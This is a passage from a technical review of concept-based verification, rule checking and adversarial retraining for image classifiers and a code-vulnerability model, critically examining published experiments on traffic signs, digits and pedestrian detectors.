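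The guarantee from Canizales and colleagues applies to one picture at a time and depends on an assumption. With 18 concepts, showing that two of them are sufficient would require testing all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways of keeping or erasing the other 16. They avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so one test is enough. They support this assumption with experiments, not a proof. The erasure is also imperfect, because removing one concept can change the strength of others.

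*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to answer from a few selected concepts, even when an opponent selects misleading ones. Despite its name, the system does not prove rules about concepts. Its theoretical bound depends on two quantities that nobody can, in general, estimate from data.

### Proofs near the output of a driving network

In an earlier paper, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed learning the concept from labelled pictures and monitoring the region while the network is in use. They examined an Audi network that computes, from images of the road, the next point for a car to steer towards. One rule was that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

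Cheng and colleagues trained a small additional network to recognise "the road bends to the right" from neurons near the driving network's output. A solver then searched for values of these neurons that make the additional network report a right bend while the driving network steers far left. As in Con_spec, the proof needs only the last layers.

The region came from the values these neurons took on training pictures, all from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. A runtime monitor raises an alarm if a new picture produces values outside the region, where the proof doesn't apply. Mangal and colleagues don't include such a monitor, so users would not know which new pictures the proofs cover.

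Simple boxes were often too loose here as well, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes recorded the smallest and largest difference between the values of neighbouring neurons. In the toy example above, $w_1 - w_2$ is between 1 and 2 for all three trucks. Adding this limit excludes the counterexample (1, 2) and proves the rule for the whole remaining region.

With this method, they proved that the network never steers far left on a right bend, provided that the neurons' values stay in the region. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on a right bend, and suspect that the network itself is the main reason. They also failed to build a working reader for some concepts. The reader for vehicles in neighbouring lanes performed little better than chance, probably because the last layers discard information that isn't needed for steering.

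This result supports another objection from Dankworth and colleagues, that simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later. A verifier could start from an earlier layer, but it would then have to analyse all the layers after it, which makes the proof harder.

Cheng and colleagues also account for mistakes by the additional network. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a picture shows a right bend that the additional network misses. The proof leaves out these pictures, so the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\gamma$. This probability can be misleading when the concept is rare. If 1% of pictures show a right bend and the additional network misses half of them, $\gamma$ is 0.5%. The guarantee then holds with probability 99.5%, although it covers only half of the right bends.

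### A second network as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider, whose *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* uses a second network to define a concept, call it a specification network. With $f$ as the driving network and $g$ as the specification network for stop signs, their rule is

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

The verifier translates every neuron of both networks into constraints and searches for a picture that breaks the rule. Xie and colleagues did this by extending Marabou, an existing verifier. They recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to share errors. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks for this purpose.

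Another specification network can restrict the proof to realistic pictures. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and applied the rule only to pictures it reproduced closely. The counterexamples they show for handwritten digits were more meaningful than those found without this restriction, which were often random noise and never resembled a real digit. However, an autoencoder may also reproduce rare pictures badly, which would exclude these hard cases from the proof.

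The experiments used 2,200 verification tasks and very small networks, with one or three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each. Xie and colleagues shrank the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels. They tested three properties:

| Property | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If $g$ recognises a class, $f$ does too | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for all networks |
| If the autoencoder accepts a picture, $f$ has high confidence in its answer | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
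| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The proofs thus came from only 50 of the 2,200 tasks. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, which helps explain the many counterexamples. They believe the low resolution explains why the rule held for traffic signs. The rule may also have held because some specification networks never recognised their class, which would make it true for every picture. Xie and colleagues don't report the specification networks' accuracy, so the published results can't rule this out.

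A counterexample also doesn't show which network is wrong. If $g$ recognises a stop sign and $f$ doesn't brake, a person has to look at the picture to decide.

Putting every neuron of two networks into one problem also limits how large the networks can be. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) discusses this work among other solver-based methods and concludes that they can't scale to large networks and high-dimensional inputs. Standard software was another obstacle because the usual format for specifications could not express a property of several networks at once, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* pointed out in 2025.

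*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) keeps to the standard format by defining a concept as a region in a latent space, where a short list of numbers represents each picture. The verifier then needs only limits on those numbers. One of the paper's rules is that the controller always turns right if the picture indicates a right turn. A proof of this rule covers a picture of a real right turn only if the picture's numbers fall inside the region.

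## Does searching for inputs that break a rule find different errors from an ordinary adversarial search?

A search can work on networks that are too large for a verifier because it only has to find one counterexample, while a proof has to cover every input in a region. An ordinary adversarial search looks for a small change to the input that changes the output. Dankworth and colleagues instead look for a small change that breaks a rule about concepts. For some rules, this can find errors that an ordinary search never returns. However, their experiments measured how well networks performed after retraining on the altered inputs, not how many different errors each search found.

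### Projected gradient descent

The most common search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point near the original picture $x$ and takes a series of small steps. At each step, it works out for every pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss, and moves the pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction. If a pixel is then more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit. With $\Pi$ for this correction and $y$ for the right class, the step is

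$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels, both at 0.5, and a network reports a stop sign when the score $2x_1 - x_2$ is above 0. The score is 0.5 at first. PGD starts at the picture itself, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.15$. One step gives the pixels (0.35, 0.65) and a score of 0.05, so the network still reports a stop sign. The next step would give (0.2, 0.8), which PGD corrects to (0.3, 0.7). The score is now −0.1, and the network misses the sign.

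Developers can also use PGD to improve a network, by training it on the altered pictures with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network this way on handwritten digits with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, 93.2% after an attack with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The measured robustness thus depends on how thoroughly the tester searches.

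Weak searches have led many researchers to overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a combination of four attacks on more than 50 published models and measured lower robustness than originally reported in all but two cases. Two causes were PGD's fixed step size and the usual loss, whose slope almost vanishes when a network is very confident, leaving PGD without a direction to follow. Even a strong attack gives only one figure for robustness, and Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, points out that two networks with the same figure may differ in how many attack steps they withstand.

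### Searching for a broken rule

Dankworth and colleagues call their method a concept-based property attack. It uses the same probes and fuzzy rules as a rule check, but searches for a small input change that lowers the rule's truth value. PGD can follow the slope of this value as it does the slope of the loss. Below, "rule attack" means this search and "output attack" means an ordinary adversarial search.

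Searching for inputs that break a rule predates this method. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge (2018)* searches for sentences on which a language model breaks logical rules, and retraining on them greatly reduced the number of breaches. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification (2026)* uses PGD to find inputs that violate a logical constraint, then trains the network on them. This method is new in allowing rules to mention concepts that the network does not output.

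The table shows invented readings for a picture of a stop sign and three altered copies. Rule 1 is "red and octagonal implies stop sign", and rule 2 is "not octagonal implies not stop sign". The truth values use Gödel logic, as in the picture experiments, with "$a$ implies $b$" computed as "not $a$, or $b$". A rule counts as breached when its truth value is below 0.5.

| | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
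|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Copy A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Copy B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.4** | 0.9 |
| Copy C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.2** |

An output attack can return copy A or copy B, because the network misses the stop sign in both. An attack on rule 1 can return only copy B, since in copy A the network also misses "red" and its output is therefore consistent with its readings. Copy C breaks rule 2, but an output attack would not return it because the output is still correct.

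### What the proofs establish

An output attack is a special case of a rule attack in which the rule's premise is "true". The rule "true implies stop sign" fails exactly when the network does not report a stop sign. Searching for inputs that break the rule "true implies not speed limit" is a targeted attack, which tries to make the network report one particular wrong class, in this case "speed limit".

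Adding a real premise $\alpha$ can only remove counterexamples. To break "$\alpha$ implies $l$", the network must fail to report $l$ while the readings still satisfy $\alpha$. Dankworth and colleagues write this as

$$\mathcal{Y}^-_{\alpha \rightarrow l} \subseteq \mathcal{Y}^-_{l},$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^-$ is the set of network outputs that count as counterexamples. It follows that an attack on rule 1 can't find a wrong output that an output attack could not also find. It could still be useful for selecting those errors in which the network kept the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

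The same proof covers rule 2, but compares it with a different output attack. Rule 2 ends in "not stop sign", so the matching attack tries to make the network report a stop sign, which the network already does on a picture of one. For finding errors, the relevant comparison is with an attack that tries to make the network miss the sign, and copy C is not a counterexample for that attack.

The smaller search space that Dankworth and colleagues describe is a smaller set of outputs that count as a successful attack. The pixels can change just as much as before, and the search may take longer because fewer outputs count as success. The result also concerns single rules. An attack on a set of rules succeeds if it breaks any one of them, so each added rule can add counterexamples.

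### Retraining on altered traffic signs

The picture experiments used three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), and a version of GTSRB with a planted shortcut. For that version, Dankworth and colleagues added a 5-by-5-pixel square to the left side of each 64-by-64-pixel picture, with a different colour for each class, so a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs.

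They trained five types of network on each dataset, using five random seeds, and then retrained them on equal numbers of unaltered and altered pictures. The altered pictures came from PGD, from the rule attack, or from a reversed rule attack that raises the rules' truth values. The reversed attack is a control, because retraining on its pictures should help less if the benefit comes from breaking rules.

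The table gives the F1 on original data for networks trained with the planted shortcut, as the mean and standard deviation over the runs.

| Network | Before retraining | PGD | Rule attack | Reversed rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 ± 0.053 | 0.965 ± 0.007 | 0.965 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.004 |
| M3 | 0.989 ± 0.002 | 0.989 ± 0.001 | 0.989 ± 0.004 | 0.989 ± 0.002 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 ± 0.035 | 0.861 ± 0.050 | 0.881 ± 0.041 | 0.862 ± 0.050 |
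| VGG-16 | 0.689 ± 0.002 | 0.988 ± 0.010 | 0.993 ± 0.002 | 0.991 ± 0.003 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 ± 0.025 | 0.926 ± 0.008 | 0.939 ± 0.007 | 0.925 ± 0.011 |

Every kind of retraining produced nearly the same improvement. The vision transformer gained 0.807 from the rule attack and 0.793 from the control, so about 98% of the gain did not depend on breaking rules. Dankworth and colleagues did not retrain any networks on unaltered pictures alone, and they don't say whether the retraining pictures still had the coloured rectangles. If the rectangles were absent, retraining would have weakened the shortcut without any attack.

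The rule attack's remaining advantage over PGD is small. It is 0.013 for the vision transformer (a little under two standard deviations) and 0.020 for ResNet-8 (less than half a standard deviation). Dankworth and colleagues call the improvement on the larger models significant but report no statistical test. Still, the advantage is fairly consistent. Across the two traffic-sign datasets, the rule attack's mean was higher than PGD's in seven of ten comparisons and equal in the other three.

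This result did not hold for the digits, where the two methods were almost equal for four networks. For VGG-16, the rule attack gave 0.913 ± 0.253 and PGD gave 0.986 ± 0.006, because some runs with the rule attack failed to converge. Five scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.913 can't have a standard deviation above 0.2, so the rule attack's figure must combine more than five results. It may combine five networks with three sets of probes each, in which case the results are not independent.

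PGD retraining also improved the F1 on original data in 13 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, which is odd because training against attacks usually makes networks worse on unaltered data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 models trained this way with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on unaltered pictures, depending on the benchmark. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts. On GTSRB without the rectangles, PGD retraining raised VGG-16's F1 from 0.880 to 0.990. The original networks had probably not finished learning, so part of the benefit may come from more training.

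### Where PGD retraining did better

Retraining with PGD gave better results on pictures altered by PGD in all 15 combinations. For the vision transformer on GTSRB, the F1 was 0.000 before retraining, 0.866 after PGD retraining, 0.689 after rule-based retraining and 0.637 after the control. Rule-based retraining therefore gave a good deal of protection against an attack that the network had not trained on. For M3, the control scored higher than rule-based retraining (0.849 against 0.788), which suggests that breaking the rules was not the reason for the protection there.

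These figures may overstate how robust the retrained networks are. Dankworth and colleagues don't say whether they ran PGD again on each retrained network or reused pictures that had fooled the original one. Reused pictures can be a much easier test. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to classify colour photographs was right on 45.8% of the pictures when the attack targeted it directly, and on 86.0% when the attack had targeted an ordinarily trained copy.

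### Did the rule attack fool the network or the probes?

Dankworth and colleagues don't report how often the rule attack broke a rule while the output stayed correct, as with copy C in the table of invented readings, but their averages for LeNet-5 on GTSRB show that this happened. The network misclassified 68.9% of the pictures altered by the rule attack and classified about 31% correctly. The share of rules that held, averaged over all pictures, fell from 0.937 to 0.212. If every correctly classified picture had kept all the rules, that share would have been at least 0.31.

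The size of the drop suggests a less interesting explanation for many of the breaches, which is that the probes contradicted one another. Each of the eight traffic-sign rules requires the network to report a certain sign exactly when the probes find all its parts. For a speed limit of 30, these are a circle, white with a red border, and the number 30. At 0.212, the average altered picture breaks more than six of the eight rules. The network predicts only one class, so at most one rule can break because the predicted sign lacks a part. The others break only if the probes find all the parts of a sign that the network did not predict. On the average altered picture, the probes must therefore have reported all the parts of more than five such signs at once, including contradictory symbols such as the numbers 30, 50 and 120.

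The probes for symbols were weak even on unaltered pictures, with an average F1 of 0.456 for LeNet-5. The attack may therefore have exploited errors in the probes more than faults in how the network connects concepts to its output. In 2025, Dankworth and colleagues expected concept readings to be easier to attack than the logic connecting them to the output, and proposed comparing separate attacks on outputs, concepts and rules. The 2026 experiments didn't attack the concepts alone.

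Some of the altered pictures may also no longer show the concept. Dankworth and colleagues chose an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 on the digits and used it for all datasets. Mądry and colleagues also used 0.3 for digits, but only 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.03, for colour photographs. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 can turn a red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the sign is no longer red, a probe that no longer detects red is correct, and the breach doesn't reveal a concept-level error.

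Retraining did not clearly make the networks follow the rules either. After retraining with the rule attack, the share of rules that held on unaltered pictures fell in 11 of the 15 combinations. This drop is also hard to interpret, because retraining changed the network's layers but not the probes that read them. For VGG-16 with the planted shortcut, the average F1 of the symbol probes fell from 0.857 to 0.011, so they had practically stopped working.

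### A test on program code

Dankworth and colleagues also tried the method on their language model for C programs, which has 0.8 billion parameters and classifies each function as vulnerable or safe. Under the rule, a function is vulnerable if it contains an unsafe memory operation and at least one warning sign, such as a missing bounds check.

PGD's tiny changes don't work on program text, so the researchers used eight kinds of edit that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a function or adding a comment, and applied them in random chains of one to four. For standard retraining, they kept the edited functions that changed the model's answer. For rule-based retraining, they kept those that changed whether the rule held. They then trained the model further on only the edited functions, whereas the picture experiments also mixed in unaltered examples.

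| | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.649 ± 0.008 | 0.514 ± 0.094 | 0.569 ± 0.046 |
| Standard retraining | 0.589 ± 0.037 | 0.407 ± 0.284 | 0.423 ± 0.167 |
| Rule-based retraining | 0.650 ± 0.003 | 0.551 ± 0.091 | 0.587 ± 0.040 |

Rule-based retraining avoided the damage that standard retraining caused, but its gain of 0.018 over the original model is well within the spread across the five runs. All three models are poor detectors. The original model's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 47% of the functions were vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of about 0.64. The table covers only unedited functions, so it doesn't show whether retraining made the model less sensitive to the edits.

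Only this experiment gives counts for the two searches. On average, 27,032 edited functions per run changed the model's answer, while 2,536 changed whether the rule held. Dankworth and colleagues cut both sets to the same size before retraining. The counts suggest that edits affect the rule much less often than the answer, but they are counts of examples, not distinct errors. If the model depends too much on function names, renaming could produce thousands of examples of that single fault. To compare the searches, someone would have to group the examples by cause and check how many causes appear in only one set. Dankworth and colleagues didn't do this for code or pictures, so their results don't show which search finds more distinct errors.

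## When does a kept or broken rule give the wrong verdict?

Many rules probably broke on the altered traffic signs because the probes contradicted one another, not because of a fault in the network. Rules can also give the wrong verdict on ordinary pictures, holding when the network is wrong or breaking when it is right.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

An "if A, then B" rule holds whenever A is false, so the leg rule holds on every picture where the leg probe detects no legs. Dankworth and colleagues warn that a network can therefore score high while relying on a shortcut.

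The traffic-sign results include examples of wrong verdicts. The table compares networks trained on ordinary signs with networks trained on signs containing planted coloured squares. "Rules kept" is the share of picture-rule pairs in which the rule holds.

| Network | Rules kept, ordinary | F1, ordinary | Rules kept, shortcut | F1, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.925 | 0.522 |
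| M3 | 0.938 | 0.985 | 0.945 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.941 | 0.831 | 0.926 | 0.296 |
| VGG-16 | 0.910 | 0.880 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Vision transformer | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.869 | 0.132 |

ResNet-8 kept almost as many rules with the shortcut as without it, although its F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.296. The vision transformer kept slightly more rules with the shortcut, but the difference is within the spread between runs.

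The form of the rules explains much of this. Each of the eight rules links one sign to its parts, so if every probe fails to detect anything, a rule breaks only when the network predicts its sign. The network predicts one sign per picture, so at least seven of the eight rules hold, a share of 0.875, even if the network guesses at random. If it always predicts a sign that no rule mentions, the share is 1.

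The remedy is to report how often the premise was true, and to calculate the breach rate from those cases alone, much as Delplanque and colleagues do. Suppose a leg probe finds a leg in 200 of 10,000 pictures, and in 20 of these the detector reports no person there. The rule holds on 99.8% of all pictures, but on only 90% of the pictures to which it applies. With fuzzy values, the corresponding breach rate in product logic is

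$$\frac{\sum_i a_i\,(1-b_i)}{\sum_i a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the truth value of the premise in case $i$ and $b_i$ that of the conclusion. Tiny readings on background pixels can still add up to a large sum, so an engineer should set them to 0 first.

A result with no breaches also proves less when the premise was true in only a few pictures. If the rule never broke in 30 independent pictures where the premise was true, the breach rate could still be as high as about 10%. A small labelled sample can show whether the probe finds the premise true too rarely. If people see legs in 20% of the sample and the probe finds them in 2%, the probe misses most legs.

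### Concepts that the network contains but doesn't use

A rule can also hold for the wrong reason when its premise is true. In the vision transformer trained with the shortcut, the probes for "octagon" and "red" had F1 scores of 0.998 and 1.000 on generated signs, while the network's own F1 on real signs was 0.132. Its layers evidently encoded a sign's shape and colour, but its output made little use of them. If such a network is given a stop sign with the coloured square, it may classify it as a stop sign because of the square. The rule "a stop sign is octagonal" still holds because the probe detects the octagon.

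Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, distinguish whether a layer contains information about a concept from how that concept relates to the prediction. A probe's accuracy shows only whether the layer contains the information.

How much this matters depends on what the rule check is for. A leg reading that the detector ignores is still evidence of a leg in the picture, so an alarm about a missed person may be right. But an engineer who concludes that the detector normally infers people from legs, but failed to this time, would be looking for the wrong fault.

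### Probes that read something else

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) examines concept activation vectors, the directions in a layer's activations along which a concept gets stronger. The weights of a linear probe form such a vector. The paper tests whether a vector represents only the concept in its label, and calls it entangled when it also represents another one. A leg probe entangled with "trousers" might respond to trousers on a washing line, which would break the leg rule although nobody is there. The paper looks for entanglement by comparing concepts in a similarity matrix. An engineer can also check for it by running the leg probe on labelled pictures of trousers without legs.

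Entanglement often starts in the probe's training data. Dankworth and colleagues generated random sign combinations to prevent it, but they also mixed in some of the original pictures to make the probes work on real signs. Those pictures bring back some of the entanglement, because the octagon and the word "STOP" always occur together on real stop signs.

Scarce data can cause errors too. The generated dataset guarantees only 15 pictures for each symbol, and a fifth of the pictures went into the test set, which could leave as few as three test pictures of a symbol. The low scores of the symbol probes may therefore reflect the dataset as much as the networks. Schwalbe and colleagues also list bias in the concept examples as a cause of wrong masks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiment with replaced backgrounds shows how large the effect of such bias can be.

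The verdict can also depend on which layer is probed. Kůr and colleagues define a concept reading as a function of one layer's activations, so "leg at layer 3" and "leg at layer 5" are different readings and can disagree. If only the earlier probe finds a leg, the network may have discarded the information between the two layers, or the later probe may be poor. Training probes on several layers with the same labels shows how often their readings disagree. Developers who retrain a network also need to retrain its probes.

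### Erasing a concept to see if the output changes

A researcher can test whether a network uses a concept by erasing it from the activations and running the remaining layers. If a detector no longer detects a person after "leg" is erased, it probably relied on that concept. However, it is difficult to erase one concept without disturbing the others.

For example, a toy layer might have two activations, with the direction (1, 0) for "leg" and (0.6, 0.8) for "trousers". The strength of a concept is the dot product of its direction and the activations. The detector computes a score for "person" by adding the two activations and subtracting 1.5, and it reports a person when the score is above 0.

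| | Activations | Leg | Trousers | Person score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Leg component removed | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Leg removed, trousers restored | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

Removing the leg component makes the detector miss the person, but it also weakens "trousers" from 2 to 0.8. When the researcher restores "trousers" to 2, the detector finds the person again, so the two methods lead to opposite conclusions about whether the detector needs the leg. The second method also has a weakness, because it raises the second activation from 1 to 2.5, which may be higher than any real picture produces.

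Canizales and colleagues proposed a general version of the second method. If the columns of $C$ are the concept directions and $t$ lists the strengths that the concepts should have afterwards, with 0 for each erased concept, the new activations are

$$r = z - C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}\,(C^{\top}z - t),$$

where $z$ is the original activation vector and $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when that doesn't exist. They compared it with two earlier methods. SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concepts and leaves one out. LEACE uses labelled examples to remove everything that a linear probe could use to detect the concept.

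Erasing one concept at a time can mislead when several concepts do the same job. Suppose a detector finds a person whenever either a leg or a face is present:

| Concepts left in the activations | Person found? |
|---|---|
| Leg and face | Yes |
| Leg only | Yes |
| Face only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Erasing the leg changes nothing here, although a leg alone is enough for a detection. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that keeps the prediction when they erase everything else, so {leg} and {face} are both abductive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction, here {leg, face}. Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. If they shared none, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, and the prediction would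 have to both change and stay the same. One of their algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds together.

The researchers applied the method to five image classifiers with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. A single picture can have many explanations, and the number depends on the erasure method. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one search found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture with the researchers' own erasure method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SpLiCE. Yet in each of the four main test cases, five or fewer explanations covered every picture with at least one erasure method, excluding pictures on which an erasure method failed from the start. On VGG19, SpLiCE often changed the prediction before any concept was erased, so the researchers dropped it for that network.

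Some explanations were plausible shortcuts, such as "harbour" for ships, but others made little sense. When CLIP classified satellite pictures of crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations. The network may use an odd feature, or the direction for "fairy" may measure something else, and the erasure test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

No published rule check appears to include an erasure test of this kind, but one would be useful for the leg rule. An engineer could erase sets of body parts from pictures in which the detector finds the person, and erase random directions of the same size as a control. If erasing sets that include "leg" changed the output no more often than erasing random directions, the rule would be checking information that the detector doesn't use.

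Kůr and colleagues offer another safeguard for concepts that a program discovers automatically. A decoder rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept readings. If the rebuilt activations have a root mean square error of $E$, and a change in the activations changes the output by at most $L$ times as much, the output error is at most $L \cdot E$. With $E = 0.1$ and $L = 3$, it is at most 0.3. A low limit means that the concepts retain nearly everything the output depends on. Five body-part probes can't rebuild a layer, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

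### How far do researchers trust internal readings?

Most of the recent debate concerns language models, and the evidence is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that internal features that seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to any faintly religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. More recently, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* calls the work important but overstated in some ways.

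Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitors that read activations, which the team considers more urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Pedestrian detectors differ from these models, but the mixed evidence is a reason to use concept readings only alongside other checks.

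### When the probe and the output fail together

A probe reads the same activations that the detector uses. If a picture of a person is so dark that the early layers register nothing, the leg probe finds no leg and the detector finds no person, so the rule holds even though the detector is wrong. Schwalbe and colleagues did not test dark pictures separately.

A rule check can catch far fewer errors when the detector and the probe tend to miss the same people. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people and the leg probe misses 30%. If the failures are independent, both miss 1.5% of people, and the rule check can reveal the 3.5% that only the detector misses. If the probe fails whenever the detector does, the rule check reveals none of the detector's misses.

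Dankworth and colleagues produced an extreme case with their reversed rule attack, which changes pictures to make the rules hold better. The table gives the results for networks trained on ordinary traffic signs.

| Network | Altered pictures misclassified | Rules kept, altered | Rules kept, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 86.5% | 0.982 | 0.937 |
| M3 | 91.3% | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| ResNet-8 | 100% | 0.998 | 0.941 |
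| VGG-16 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Vision transformer | 100% | 0.997 | 0.827 |

The networks were nearly always wrong about the pictures that the attack altered, yet the rules held more often on these than on unaltered pictures. So outputs and probes can be wrong together without breaking a rule. This result doesn't show how often that happens on ordinary pictures, because the attack searched for changes that satisfy the rules. Some of the rules may also have held only because the probes detected no concepts.

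An engineer can easily measure the share of joint failures with labelled pictures, by comparing how often the leg probe finds a visible leg on people the detector found and on people it missed. A much lower rate for missed people means that the failures are linked. The engineer should repeat the calculation for darkness, fog and other conditions, because a good result for people behind vans may not hold for people at night.

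Reading from an earlier layer reduces the overlap between the probe and the output, but both still depend on the same camera and first layers. A separate network avoids the shared layers, and a laser scanner also avoids the shared camera. Like the monitor that compares a detector with DINO, these alternatives need more computing or more equipment.

### Rules that are wrong

Schwalbe and colleagues warn that rules can carry human bias, such as assumptions about anatomy, and so lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, if a car applied the rule that people have legs by discarding every person detection in which a probe finds no leg, it would be more likely to ignore someone who has lost both legs, or a wheelchair user with a blanket over theirs. The rule that Schwalbe and colleagues tested accepts any of five body parts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. It is safer to respond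 to a breach by checking the detection again than by deleting it. Developers can also use labelled pictures to compare breach rates between groups of people.

Even short rule lists can contain mistakes. Under one of the traffic-sign rules from Dankworth and colleagues, a sign means "no entry" exactly when it is round and white with a red border. A speed limit sign for 30 also fits that description, so the rule breaks even when the network classifies the sign correctly and every probe is right. The same happens with four other signs in their list.

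This may explain much of why the networks did not score higher. When the share of rules that held is 0.94, about one rule is broken for every two pictures. If half of the pictures showed such signs, the no-entry rule alone would produce this result, even with perfect networks and probes. When the researchers retrained VGG-16 on pictures from the rule attack but kept the old probes, the F1 for "circle" fell from 1.000 to 0.463, yet the share of rules that held rose from 0.910 to 0.956. The share may have risen because the faulty rule is not broken when the probe misses the circle.

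The rules for handwritten digits contradict each other. One requires a crossing in every 8, and another allows crossings only in 4s and 7s. Every correctly classified 8 therefore breaks at least one of these rules, whether or not the probe detects a crossing. A third rule requires a crossing in every 7, although many people write a 7 without a bar.

A program can find contradictions of this kind before anyone runs a network. Ten digits and six yes-or-no concepts give only 640 combinations, so the program can try them all and list every digit for which none satisfies the rules. It can't find the mistake about the number 7, because that rule is consistent with the others. To find that mistake, someone has to check the rules against labelled examples, as Delplanque and colleagues did with family relations.

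### Unusual scenes

A sensible rule can have exceptions. A leg on an advertising poster may break the leg rule even if the detector correctly reports that nobody is there. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) targets such scenes. It defines a picture or video as anomalous if its true labels break a given rule. One of its rules requires a baby in a video to be in front of an adult who is watching it. A video of an unattended baby breaks this rule even if a network describes the scene perfectly.

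Ordinary training data may contain no scenes that break a given rule, so Ascárate and colleagues constructed examples from activations. For the rule "if A, then B", they combined the activations from a picture that contains A with those from another that lacks B. It follows logically that the combination breaks the rule. They compared networks trained on these examples with a simple score that combines the concept probabilities as if the concepts were independent.

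| Dataset | Rules | AUC, simple score | AUC, trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, videos of simulated collisions | 26 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| Open Images, photographs | 16 | 0.821 | 0.899 |
| VidOR, everyday videos | 35 | 0.490 | 0.724 |

On VidOR, the concept readings were very weak (mean average precision 0.057), and the simple score recognised scenes that really broke a rule no better than chance. Without the constructed examples, the trained networks scored 0.500 on all three datasets because they learned to treat every scene as normal.

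When an unusual scene is a real exception to a rule, the breach is a false alarm for someone looking for network errors. Suppose 10,000 pictures satisfy a rule's premise and 2% of them are real exceptions. If network errors break the rule in another 50 pictures, 200 of the 250 breaches are false alarms, even with perfect probes. These false alarms may still be useful, because unusual scenes are good candidates for further training data.

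Rules that a program extracts from data are especially prone to this problem. Ascárate and colleagues warn that such rules can reflect coincidences and so flag legitimate but uncommon cases. One rule in their tests requires a picture with a land vehicle to contain both a bicycle and a car, so a photograph of a bus on an empty road breaks it.

The breach score alone doesn't show whether a breach came from an unusual scene, a network error or a bad probe reading. People can estimate the proportions by inspecting a random sample of breaches and recording the cause of each. If 30 of 100 sampled breaches are network errors, the true share among all breaches is probably between about 21% and 40%. When one kind of exception, such as posters, recurs, the engineer can add it to the rule, but this requires a new concept and a probe that reads it reliably.

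## Which errors does each method catch, and how much does it cover?

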